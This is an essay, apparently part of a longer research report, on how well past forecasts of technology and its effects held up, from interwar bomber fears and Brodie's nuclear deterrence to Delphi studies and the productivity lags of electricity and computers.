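Many people in Britain came to believe something similar. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior member of the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, argued that defenders would have to find a few aircraft in perhaps a hundred cubic miles of cloud, so the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than he killed yours. His conclusion was almost the opposite of Douhet's, because he wanted the world to abolish air forces if it could also control civil aviation. Advocates of the bomber adopted the phrase anyway, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Threat*.

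Officials had meanwhile turned the fear into numbers. Richard Titmuss described how in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of his official history of British social policy during the war. In 1917–18 German aeroplanes had made sixteen night raids on London, which caused about 52 casualties, dead and injured, per ton of bombs. In 1924 the Air Staff adopted fifty as a reasonable figure for crowded cities. It then kept raising its estimate of the tonnage, from 100 tons on the first day of a war to 644 tons a day by 1937. A government committee that year assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. About 600 tons a day is enough to produce that result:

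600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1.8 million casualties, a third of them dead.

Titmuss reported in *The Expected Consequences* that most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs had come from. After reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in 1938, the department planning air-raid precautions raised the estimate to 72.

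Titmuss set such figures against the outcome in *Arithmetic of Stress*:

| | Pre-war planning figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest day's bombing of London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons (the highest German claim) |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50–72 | 15–20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |
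| Houses damaged | 1–2 million in a year | About 3.5 million in the whole war |

The planners' main error was overestimating how many people each ton of bombs would kill. The sixty-day attack they feared implied about 36,000 tons. Germany never managed an attack that concentrated, but over the whole war it dropped about twice that tonnage on the United Kingdom and killed a tenth as many people as the planners had predicted.

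Casualties were lower than planners had forecast partly because their shelters and evacuation, prompted in part by the fear of bombing, saved lives. Titmuss also blamed weak historical evidence that officials had accepted uncritically, a lack of research on explosives, and exaggerated ideas of German strength. But the planners underestimated homelessness. Bombing drove thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian it killed, and the authorities were not ready for them.

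Predictions of psychiatric casualties were less accurate. In 1938 a group of eminent London psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three or four million cases within six months. In *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss reported that fewer people with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids, and that suicides fell. Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004) re-examined the medical evidence in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* because later historians suspected that many cases had gone unreported. They found little sign of a rise in admissions for mental illness, but left open whether stress had caused stomach trouble and other physical complaints. About half a million more people left Greater London around the outbreak of war, when they expected bombing, than during the bombing of 1940–41.

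### Radar, fighters and factories

Douhet's twenty-to-one calculation assumed that defenders wouldn't know which target the bombers had chosen. Radar made that assumption false. Stations on the British coast detected approaching aircraft, and control rooms sent fighters to meet them, so one force could protect many targets. Military History Matters' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* recounts that the losses drove the Germans to bomb at night. The bombers then got through, but London kept working.

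Baldwin had described the technology of 1932 accurately, but in 1935 British scientists first showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft. In March 1936, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*, a member of parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether improvements had made his statement untrue. He replied that there had been valuable progress and that saying more would be against the public interest. Secrecy made sense, but it left the public with a forecast that the government was beginning to have reason to doubt.

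The Allies bombed Germany far more heavily than Germany had bombed Britain. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a large official inquiry whose staff inspected bombed factories and questioned thousands of Germans, estimated that the bombing killed at least 305,000 people and left 7.5 million homeless. Morale fell, and people lost faith in victory and in their leaders. The survey concluded that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender, but they had no such vote, the police were watching them, and most kept going to work. Douhet had predicted the misery fairly well but did not convincingly explain how it would make a dictatorship surrender.

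Production was also more resilient than he expected. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, the year in which the Allies hit every known aircraft plant. Many factories had been running a single shift, so they had spare capacity. Machine tools often survived when the roof collapsed, and managers split production among small sites. In October 1943, the Americans sent 228 bombers beyond the range of their escorts to attack the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt, and lost 62. The raids cut output there sharply for a time, but the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

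Bombing became much more effective once the Allies controlled the air. They won that control by seeking out enemy aircraft, which Douhet had advised against as a waste of time. American commanders ordered their long-range fighters to do this in early 1944, and within months the fighters had destroyed the German fighter force's ability to resist. Bombers could then return to the same targets until repair crews gave up. Synthetic oil production fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 by September. Raids on railways and canals then stopped coal from reaching the factories, and the German economy collapsed over the winter.

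The survey judged Allied air power "decisive" in western Europe, but this only weakly supports Douhet, because the Allied plan relied on ground armies to finish the war, and much of the bombing prepared the way for them. Japan came closer to what he expected, since it surrendered before anyone invaded its main islands. But by August 1945 American submarines and mines had cut off most of its shipping, and the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it, so bombing was one of several pressures on Japan to surrender.

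### The price of believing it

Titmuss largely defended the British planners on the grounds that preparing for the worst was their job. Even a 10% chance of 600,000 deaths would justify stocking up on supplies such as stretchers. But the forecast's mistakes also shaped some of the preparations. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops, mainly to control crowds fleeing the city. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939, but there was little planning for where people would live after a raid wrecked their homes.

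British rearmament followed the same theory, favouring bombers over fighters until the government began to shift the balance at the end of 1937. The resulting bomber force then proved unable to do its job. According to the survey, the bomber force gave up daylight attacks on German industry in 1940 because of its losses, and then found that its crews could not locate the factories often enough at night.

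Fear of the bomber also affected diplomacy. Winston Churchill, whom Titmuss quotes in *The Expected Consequences*, later recalled that any minister weighing a quarrel with Hitler had to picture London wrecked and its people dead. The government expected hundreds of thousands of deaths within two months, which gave it a strong reason to put off war. This was one reason Britain made concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938, but ministers also doubted the strength of their army and knew how little the public wanted another war.

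### Brodie and the atomic bomb

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. He stopped studying sea power within days and began a book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* quotes the book's most famous passage, in which he wrote that the purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

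Brodie (1946) began with the bomb's effect on air defence. In *Implications for Military Policy*, one of his two chapters in the book, he accepted that fighters and anti-aircraft guns could be extremely effective against ordinary bombers. If a defence shoots down 10% of the attackers on every raid, only about a third of the original aircraft remain after ten raids, and few air forces can sustain such losses. But if each of a hundred bombers carries an atomic bomb and the defence shoots down 90% of them, the remaining ten can still destroy up to ten cities. Douhet's belief that enough bombers would get through had been wrong for high explosive, but atomic bombs made it close to right. Douhet's editors point out in a 1983 reprint that Brodie called Douhet's errors considerable and sometimes crude, yet wrote in 1953 that Douhet's thoughts were more valid than they had been in his lifetime.

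In passages that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, Brodie warned that the bomb would encourage aggression if a country could use it without fear of retaliation in kind. He therefore thought the first task was to make sure that the United States could strike back after an attack. He did not think the bomb would bring peace by itself, and he expected political crises to continue.

Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them, and this argument has held up well. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an all-out war with each other, despite dangerous crises over Berlin and Cuba. Both spent heavily on submarines and protected missiles that could survive a first strike, as his argument required. He went too far in adding that armed forces could have "almost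 no other useful purpose". By 1950 the United States was fighting a large conventional war in Korea. Nuclear weapons also did not deter every attack on the countries that had them. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons deserved little credit for preventing a third world war because the great powers had other reasons to avoid one. They remembered the second, and the two strongest countries had won it and were fairly content with their position. Soviet doctrine favored revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West, and Soviet leaders knew how much American industry could produce in a long war. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the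 fifth floor, since the higher jump is worse to think about but anyone who finds life tolerable will avoid both.

The comparison between conventional and nuclear war is flawed because leaders who start conventional wars usually don't expect a catastrophe. Europeans in 1939 remembered the First World War, and Hitler had fought in it. The bombing survey's interviews with his surviving advisers and generals indicate that he planned a series of short campaigns, each finished before his enemies were ready, and this worked until 1940. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied similarly that nuclear weapons leave very little room for such hopes, because even the winning side can lose its cities in an afternoon.

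Mueller's argument is still a good reason not to attribute the long peace entirely to nuclear weapons. Nobody can rerun post-war history without them. The long peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of getting to 2026 without one would be about 44%. Brodie's forecast came true, but this record can't show whether deterrence was reliable or the world was moderately lucky.

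### Kennedy's twenty-five nuclear powers

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. By the end of the 1970s China had joined the four, Israel almost certainly had weapons, and India had tested a device without building an arsenal. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan and North Korea.

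Kennedy was warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he used the figure to argue for a ban on nuclear tests, so it would be unfair to score it as an unconditional prediction. Still, many people at the time thought nuclear weapons were likely to spread rapidly, and the number of nuclear-armed states hasn't reached the bottom of his range half a century after his deadline.

Treaties are part of the explanation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Membership alone can't show how much the treaty changed, because countries that didn't want a bomb were also the readiest to sign. Iraq and Libya signed and then ran secret weapons programmes. Inspections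 and export controls probably did more to make a programme slow and risky than to change a determined government's mind.

Alliances better explain why some rich countries never built a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry and the scientists to do it, but relied on American protection instead. The United States also used its protection as leverage in the 1970s to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Cost mattered for countries such as Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and gave up its programme in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. But cost can't be the main explanation, since Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite being much poorer than Sweden.

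### Why the forecasts fared differently

The military historian Trevor Dupuy found that weapons had become far more lethal since 1600 while average daily casualty rates in battle had mostly fallen, because armies changed how they fought. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* quotes his conclusion that no new weapon had altered the balance of power until an army developed suitable tactics for it. He considered strategic nuclear weapons a possible exception, and added that nobody had yet tested their effects in war.

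The bomber followed Dupuy's rule. Douhet assumed that defenders would not change their behaviour, but they responded with radar, shelters, evacuation and scattered factories. Each response reduced the effect of bombing, and Douhet's forecast needed almost the full effect because bombing had to break a country before its army could fight. Brodie's forecast about nuclear weapons depended on fewer steps and left much less room for adaptation. A few bombs had to get through, leaders had to know this, and they had to prefer their country's survival to whatever they might win. Once both sides have large arsenals that can survive an attack, shelters and dispersed industry do little to change that calculation. Strategists who compare AI with nuclear weapons need to explain why rivals could not adapt to AI as defenders adapted to the bomber.

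The spread of nuclear weapons depended on separate decisions by dozens of governments. Under military–economic adaptationism, one would expect rivals to copy such a powerful weapon, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China did. But a country protected by an ally could get much of the benefit without building its own bomb. In 1963 a forecaster could have made a good list of the countries able to build a bomb within fifteen years. To predict which of them would build one, the forecaster also needed to know whom each country feared, who had promised to defend it, and whether it believed the promise.

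## Mid-century forecasts of the year 2000

The bomber and the atomic bomb are useful cases, but famous forecasts are a poor guide to how well forecasters usually do. Sceptics like to quote *The New York Times*, which suggested in October 1903 that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Defenders can answer with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites in 1945. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) observed that in most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible, each side lists a few hits or failures that support its view.

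Neither list gives a hit rate, because both leave out the rest of the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster makes 200 predictions and gets 50 wrong, while another makes 60 and also gets 50 wrong. A critic could list 50 failures for either of them, although the first was right 75% of the time and the second 17%. A scorer needs all their predictions to see the difference. Complete lists have biases too, since forecasters choose the questions and scorers choose which forecasters to check, but a scorer who works through a whole list can't leave out the predictions that contradict a preferred conclusion.

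Several of the best-known lists of forecasts for the year 2000 date from the 1960s, when that year was still distant enough to be interesting but people could already plan for it.

### How RAND questioned its experts

RAND, a think tank that began as the research arm of the US Air Force, wanted expert opinions about future technology without the usual problems of a meeting, where the loudest person can win and people dislike backing down in front of their peers. Its researchers developed the Delphi method, which they named, as a joke, after the Greek oracle. It works roughly as follows:

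1. Experts answer a written questionnaire without knowing who else is taking part. For each possible event, they estimate when it will happen.
2. The researchers work out the median date and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
3. They send these figures back and ask anyone with an outlying answer to explain it.
4. They summarise the reasons, send them to the whole panel and invite everyone to answer again.

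*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) was the first well-known forecast of this kind. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart, with an average of only 14 or 15 replies per round.

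The experts' answers usually converged, but that doesn't show they were getting closer to the truth. When the science panel first estimated when drugs to change personality would be widely used, its median answer was 2050. The median fell to 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and some panellists had joined or left, so they could not say what had caused the shift.

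Here are some of the panels' expectations:

| Event | Median or summary forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, simple birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | The pill was on sale in the US from 1960 |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
| People land on the Moon | 1968–70 | 1969 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None by 2000 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station by 2000 |
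| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | None by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | None by 2000 |
| People land on Mars | By 2000 | None by 2000 |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |

Theodore Gordon later reviewed the study himself in *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016). He counted organ transplants, artificial organs, central data banks and automated translation among the forecasts that were on target, and fusion, weather control, population and Mars among the big misses. This scoring is generous because it mostly ignores dates. For example, the science panel expected automated translation by the mid-1970s, decades before it was good enough for most people to rely on. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective for RAND, was similarly informal.

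The population forecast is easier to judge because it has an obvious baseline. The panel put the 1963 population at about 3.1 billion, growing by roughly 2% a year. Continuing that growth to 2000 gives just under 6.5 billion. The experts expected growth to slow sooner than it did, and their forecast was a billion too low, so simple extrapolation would have been more accurate.

The space panel correctly predicted the Moon landing, for which the United States already had a programme and a deadline, but wrongly assumed that the spending would continue. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and work on the Moon base never started. Building a base depended on political decisions as well as technical capability, and a panel of space specialists had no special knowledge of the politics.

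Later users of Delphi had doubts too. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. Its predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, which employed dozens of researchers to think about the future. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work. It listed one hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century.

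In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each of the hundred forecasts independently on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (a prediction that baffled the judge). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The judges differed a good deal, especially on vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". But the futurist Andy Hines got a similar result when he rated the same forecasts on his own, finding that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close.

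Whether 45% is good depends on how hard the forecasts were, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they thought of the same list. It is easier to say that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers probabilities from 17% to 83%, so Muehlhauser inferred that they put the main hundred above 83%. If they had given each one a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been

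0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45,

much worse than the 0.25 they could have had by saying 50% every time. In fairness, Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. It is hard to square that with a list headed "very likely".

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with about half at most in any other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. At the same 90% confidence, the computing forecasts would have scored 0.17, comfortably better than guessing.

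Albright's explanation is that computing already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, visible in 1967. Cheaper components made more complicated uses possible. They also made experiments cheaper, so more people contributed improvements and the trend continued. He advised forecasters to look for other technologies with the same pattern.

I think that's a convincing account of why computing did well, but it is less useful as advice, because other trends looked just as solid in 1967. A typical airliner flew at a little over 300 kilometres an hour in the mid-1930s and at about 900 by 1960. Another threefold increase would have had passengers crossing the Atlantic at 2,700 kilometres an hour by the end of the century. Apart from the Concorde and its short-lived Soviet rival, airliners have stayed at around 900. Faster flight used far more fuel and made a sonic boom that people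 on the ground would not tolerate. A forecaster needs a reason to think a trend will continue, and in 1967 the reasons to expect further progress were not obviously better for computing than for aircraft.

### Why other reviews range from 14% to 76%

Later reviews support the finding about computing, but the overall hit rates they report differ so widely that the scoring rules need as much attention as the results.

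Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported the highest accuracy rate. They took 81 forecasts about the technology of 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

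Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use, even if no army had adopted it. They chose this lenient rule because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and on whether there is a war, and they wanted to judge the technology separately. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", which made some forecasts bolder than the forecasters had intended. They did not count technologies that nobody on the list had foreseen, and they admitted that this was a serious gap, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected.

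Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter test. They assessed forecasts that named a year, and counted one as correct only if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would be right only if the event came between 1994 and 2006. By this rule, as Kott and Perconti report, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those covering eleven years or more. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which counts against the idea that technologists are always too optimistic. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the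 rest, but they could not explain why from their data.

In a much smaller study in 1981, researchers put together 18 scenarios for mental health care, and their panel predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some forecasting skill, but it's hard to say how much from 18 predictions.

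### Are futurists' records good enough?

Tyler Cowen challenged people who predict a dramatic future for AI to say how good past thinkers had been at similar predictions, without picking those who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he took up the challenge. He paid Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who owed their fame to their stories rather than their forecasts.

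The researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored hundreds of predictions. They also rated the difficulty of each, from things already generally known to things no existing trend suggested. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke, and not at all by Heinlein. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. He also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it.

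Karnofsky concluded that the three forecasters were mediocre but not hopeless. He argued that they had mostly guessed off the cuff, and that people should take today's AI forecasts more seriously because far more work goes into them.

A harsher review of popular futurists rated the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%. It found that the designer Buckminster Fuller had made too few checkable predictions to rate, and that his record on those few was poor. The reviewer mainly criticized the futurists' methods. Kaku treated quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as cures for almost everything and assumed that all of them would improve exponentially, while others relied on a superficial knowledge of the fields they wrote about. These habits, which accompanied poor forecasts, come close to forecasting from a master variable.

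The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people and partly because they set different standards. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts are informative, and forecasts that come true half the time can be very informative. Suppose well-informed people in 1964 would have given a typical Asimov prediction a 10% chance. If half of his predictions came true, hearing him make one should have raised their estimate to 50%. If they would have said 50% anyway, he told them nothing new. Nobody surveyed those people, so any such comparison depends on difficulty ratings that researchers assigned decades later, when they already knew the outcomes.

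There is also some reason to doubt that more work makes forecasts much more accurate. Kahn and Wiener had a research institute's support and scored 45%, about the same as Asimov, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. The studies support a modest version of Karnofsky's view, that thoughtful people can foresee a fair number of inventions decades ahead. They provide little evidence about how well people can predict how a single invention will change everything else, because very few of the scored predictions were of that kind.

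### Free electricity and the end of work

Two well-known forecasts from the period did concern effects. Both are famous failures, so they show how such forecasts can go wrong but not how often they do.

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". People still argue over whether he meant nuclear fission or fusion, which was then largely secret. If he meant fission, he was right about the technology's potential. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened three years later, and by 2000 nuclear plants produced about a fifth of the country's electricity. But customers still paid for electricity by the unit. Uranium is cheap, but even free fuel would have lowered bills only slightly, because they also have to cover the wires to people's homes and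 the high cost of building the plants.

The second forecast came from the political left. *The Triple Revolution* (Agger, Armstrong and colleagues, 1964), a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, argued that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between work and income, because industry would be able to produce almost without limit with fewer and fewer workers. The signatories wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, and warned that without drastic changes of this sort the country would face "unprecedented economic and social disorder". One signatory, Robert Heilbroner, argued three years later that inventions come in a fixed order.

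Congress did not guarantee incomes, so the warning's condition was largely met. But American unemployment fell from just over 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of jobs outside farming rose from about 58 million to 132 million by 2000. The riots and protests of the late 1960s had more to do with race, policing and the Vietnam War than with machines replacing workers, though a lenient scorer might give the memorandum credit for predicting social disorder. The memorandum correctly predicted that automation would let factories produce far more with roughly the same number of people. It did not anticipate how many people would find work in hospitals, schools, offices and restaurants, partly because a richer population wanted more of their services.

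RAND's automation panel worried about the same thing that year. It expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the work force by the late 1970s. A third of the panel expected social upheaval, while the majority thought retraining, new kinds of jobs and similar measures would prevent the worst. The majority was closer to being right, though most of the new jobs appeared without the large programmes the panel had in mind.

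### Were effects harder to forecast?

Most of the scored lists can't be used to answer this because their compilers left out effects. Albright scored technical innovations. Kott and Perconti set aside forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020, even though many of them looked "exceptionally prescient". Karnofsky looked for predictions that resembled advances in AI and avoided subjects such as population trends.

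The one direct comparison of predictions about technology with predictions about its effects covers an earlier period. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked American predictions of both kinds. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and the predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else, which suggests that knowing a technology is not enough to foresee its results.

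Some forecasts about society have done well, however. Muehlhauser gives several that are precise enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 4% of the actual figure. Another, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. Both quantities change slowly, and people had been measuring them for years. A third forecast, from 1967, had installed power in the European Economic Community growing a hundredfold from 1970, to 370,000 megawatts in 2000. The 1970 figure is so small that the forecast must refer to nuclear power. Even the larger European Union of 2000 had only about a third of the predicted capacity. Its members knew how to build reactors, but most stopped ordering them after the 1980s.

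So a forecast's accuracy may depend more on whether it follows a slow, well-measured trend or relies on decisions that people haven't yet made than on whether it concerns capabilities or effects. Effect forecasts rely on such decisions more often, though the capability forecast of a Moon base did too. Effect forecasts are also more often too vague to score. A scorer can check a forecast of world population, but would struggle to say whether automation had caused "social upheavals". If scorers drop the vague forecasts and keep the population tables, the remaining effect forecasts will look more accurate than effect forecasts in general.

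## Electricity, computers and the internet

Few of the scored forecasts for the year 2000 concerned what a single invention would do to everything around it. Electricity, computers and the internet are good cases for that question, because all three did transform economies and daily life. People who put one of them at the centre of a forecast had picked the right technology, but they could still be wrong about its effects in several ways:

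- In an error of direction, the forecaster expects a rise and gets a fall, or the reverse.
- In an error of size, the effect goes the expected way but is much larger or smaller.
- In an error of timing, the effect arrives much earlier or later than the forecast date.

A forecast that is right about the size of a change but wrong about its timing can look wrong about both until enough years have passed. Suppose an engineer in 1899 had forecast that electric motors would double American factory workers' output per hour within ten years. Output per hour rose by only 14% by 1909, but by 1929 it was 120% above its 1899 level. The forecast would have been about right on the size of the increase and up to twenty years too early.

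### A motor on every machine

Before electricity, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines below. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and how one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

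Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. Factories then changed over in stages:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines a shorter shaft and its own motor, so that they could stop one department without stopping the rest.
3. Eventually they put a motor on each machine, took down the shafts and rearranged the factory.

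Saving energy mattered little because power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so cutting the coal bill by a quarter lowered total costs by less than 1%. The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Managers could place machines in the order in which the work passed through them, cranes could travel where the shafts had been, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

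Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long this took to affect the whole sector:

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing the dynamo with the computer. Owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked, and giving each machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving a group of machines with one motor. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. Electricity took time to become cheap, too. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) estimates that its real price fell by 1.3% a year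 between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

Electricity explains only part of the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that all of them used. But war and new laws had also ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to economise on labour. They could also hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates.

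Britain electrified its factories too, and by the late 1930s had caught up with the United States in how widely it used electric power. Its manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the gap to management and schooling. A forecaster who knew only the technology could have got the direction right in both countries, but not the size. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds a theory of national power on differences in how well countries spread a technology.)

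### What the engineers foresaw

Some engineers foresaw how electric motors would change factories. At a meeting in 1895, one predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, and within nine years another called them an "inestimable boon". In 1904 G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to rule out group drive, in which one motor runs several machines. F. B. Duncan made a more useful forecast in 1904 because he identified a bottleneck. He said there would be no permanent advance until toolmakers designed machines and motors for each other, and a 1928 textbook described that redesign as a trend still under way.

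These men are not a fair sample, because Devine was looking for people who had understood the change. In the 1890s most engineers advised against giving machines their own motors, except for the largest ones. But even the enthusiasts tended to expect the change too soon. David called this "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because people see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead of them.

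### Computers and the missing productivity

American companies had bought many computers by the 1980s, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox. According to David's figures, total factor productivity in the private economy grew about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but only 0.04% a year from then until 1989.

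Economists suspected that the statistics didn't capture the gains from computers, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that the gains needed more time. David thought there was some truth in all three explanations. The economy had shifted towards services, whose output is hard to measure, but this explained only about 12% of the slowdown. Computers also created work. Owning a personal computer could cost a company ten times its purchase price, once support, training and the time staff lost to new software were included.

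David himself emphasized how long new technologies take to spread. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. When Solow wrote, computers had therefore spread about as far through the economy as electric power had spread through factories around 1900. David also showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway.

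The recovery came sooner than that comparison implied. From 1995 to 2004 American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice its pace over the previous two decades, and economists gave computers much of the credit. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1996 that the country was experiencing a "perhaps once-in-a-century" event. Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt got the timing wrong when they warned in 1997 that the economy might face an extended transition, because the faster growth had already begun. Greenspan had the direction and timing right but probably overestimated the size. The boom roughly matched the pace of the 1950s and 1960s, and it lasted less than half as long.

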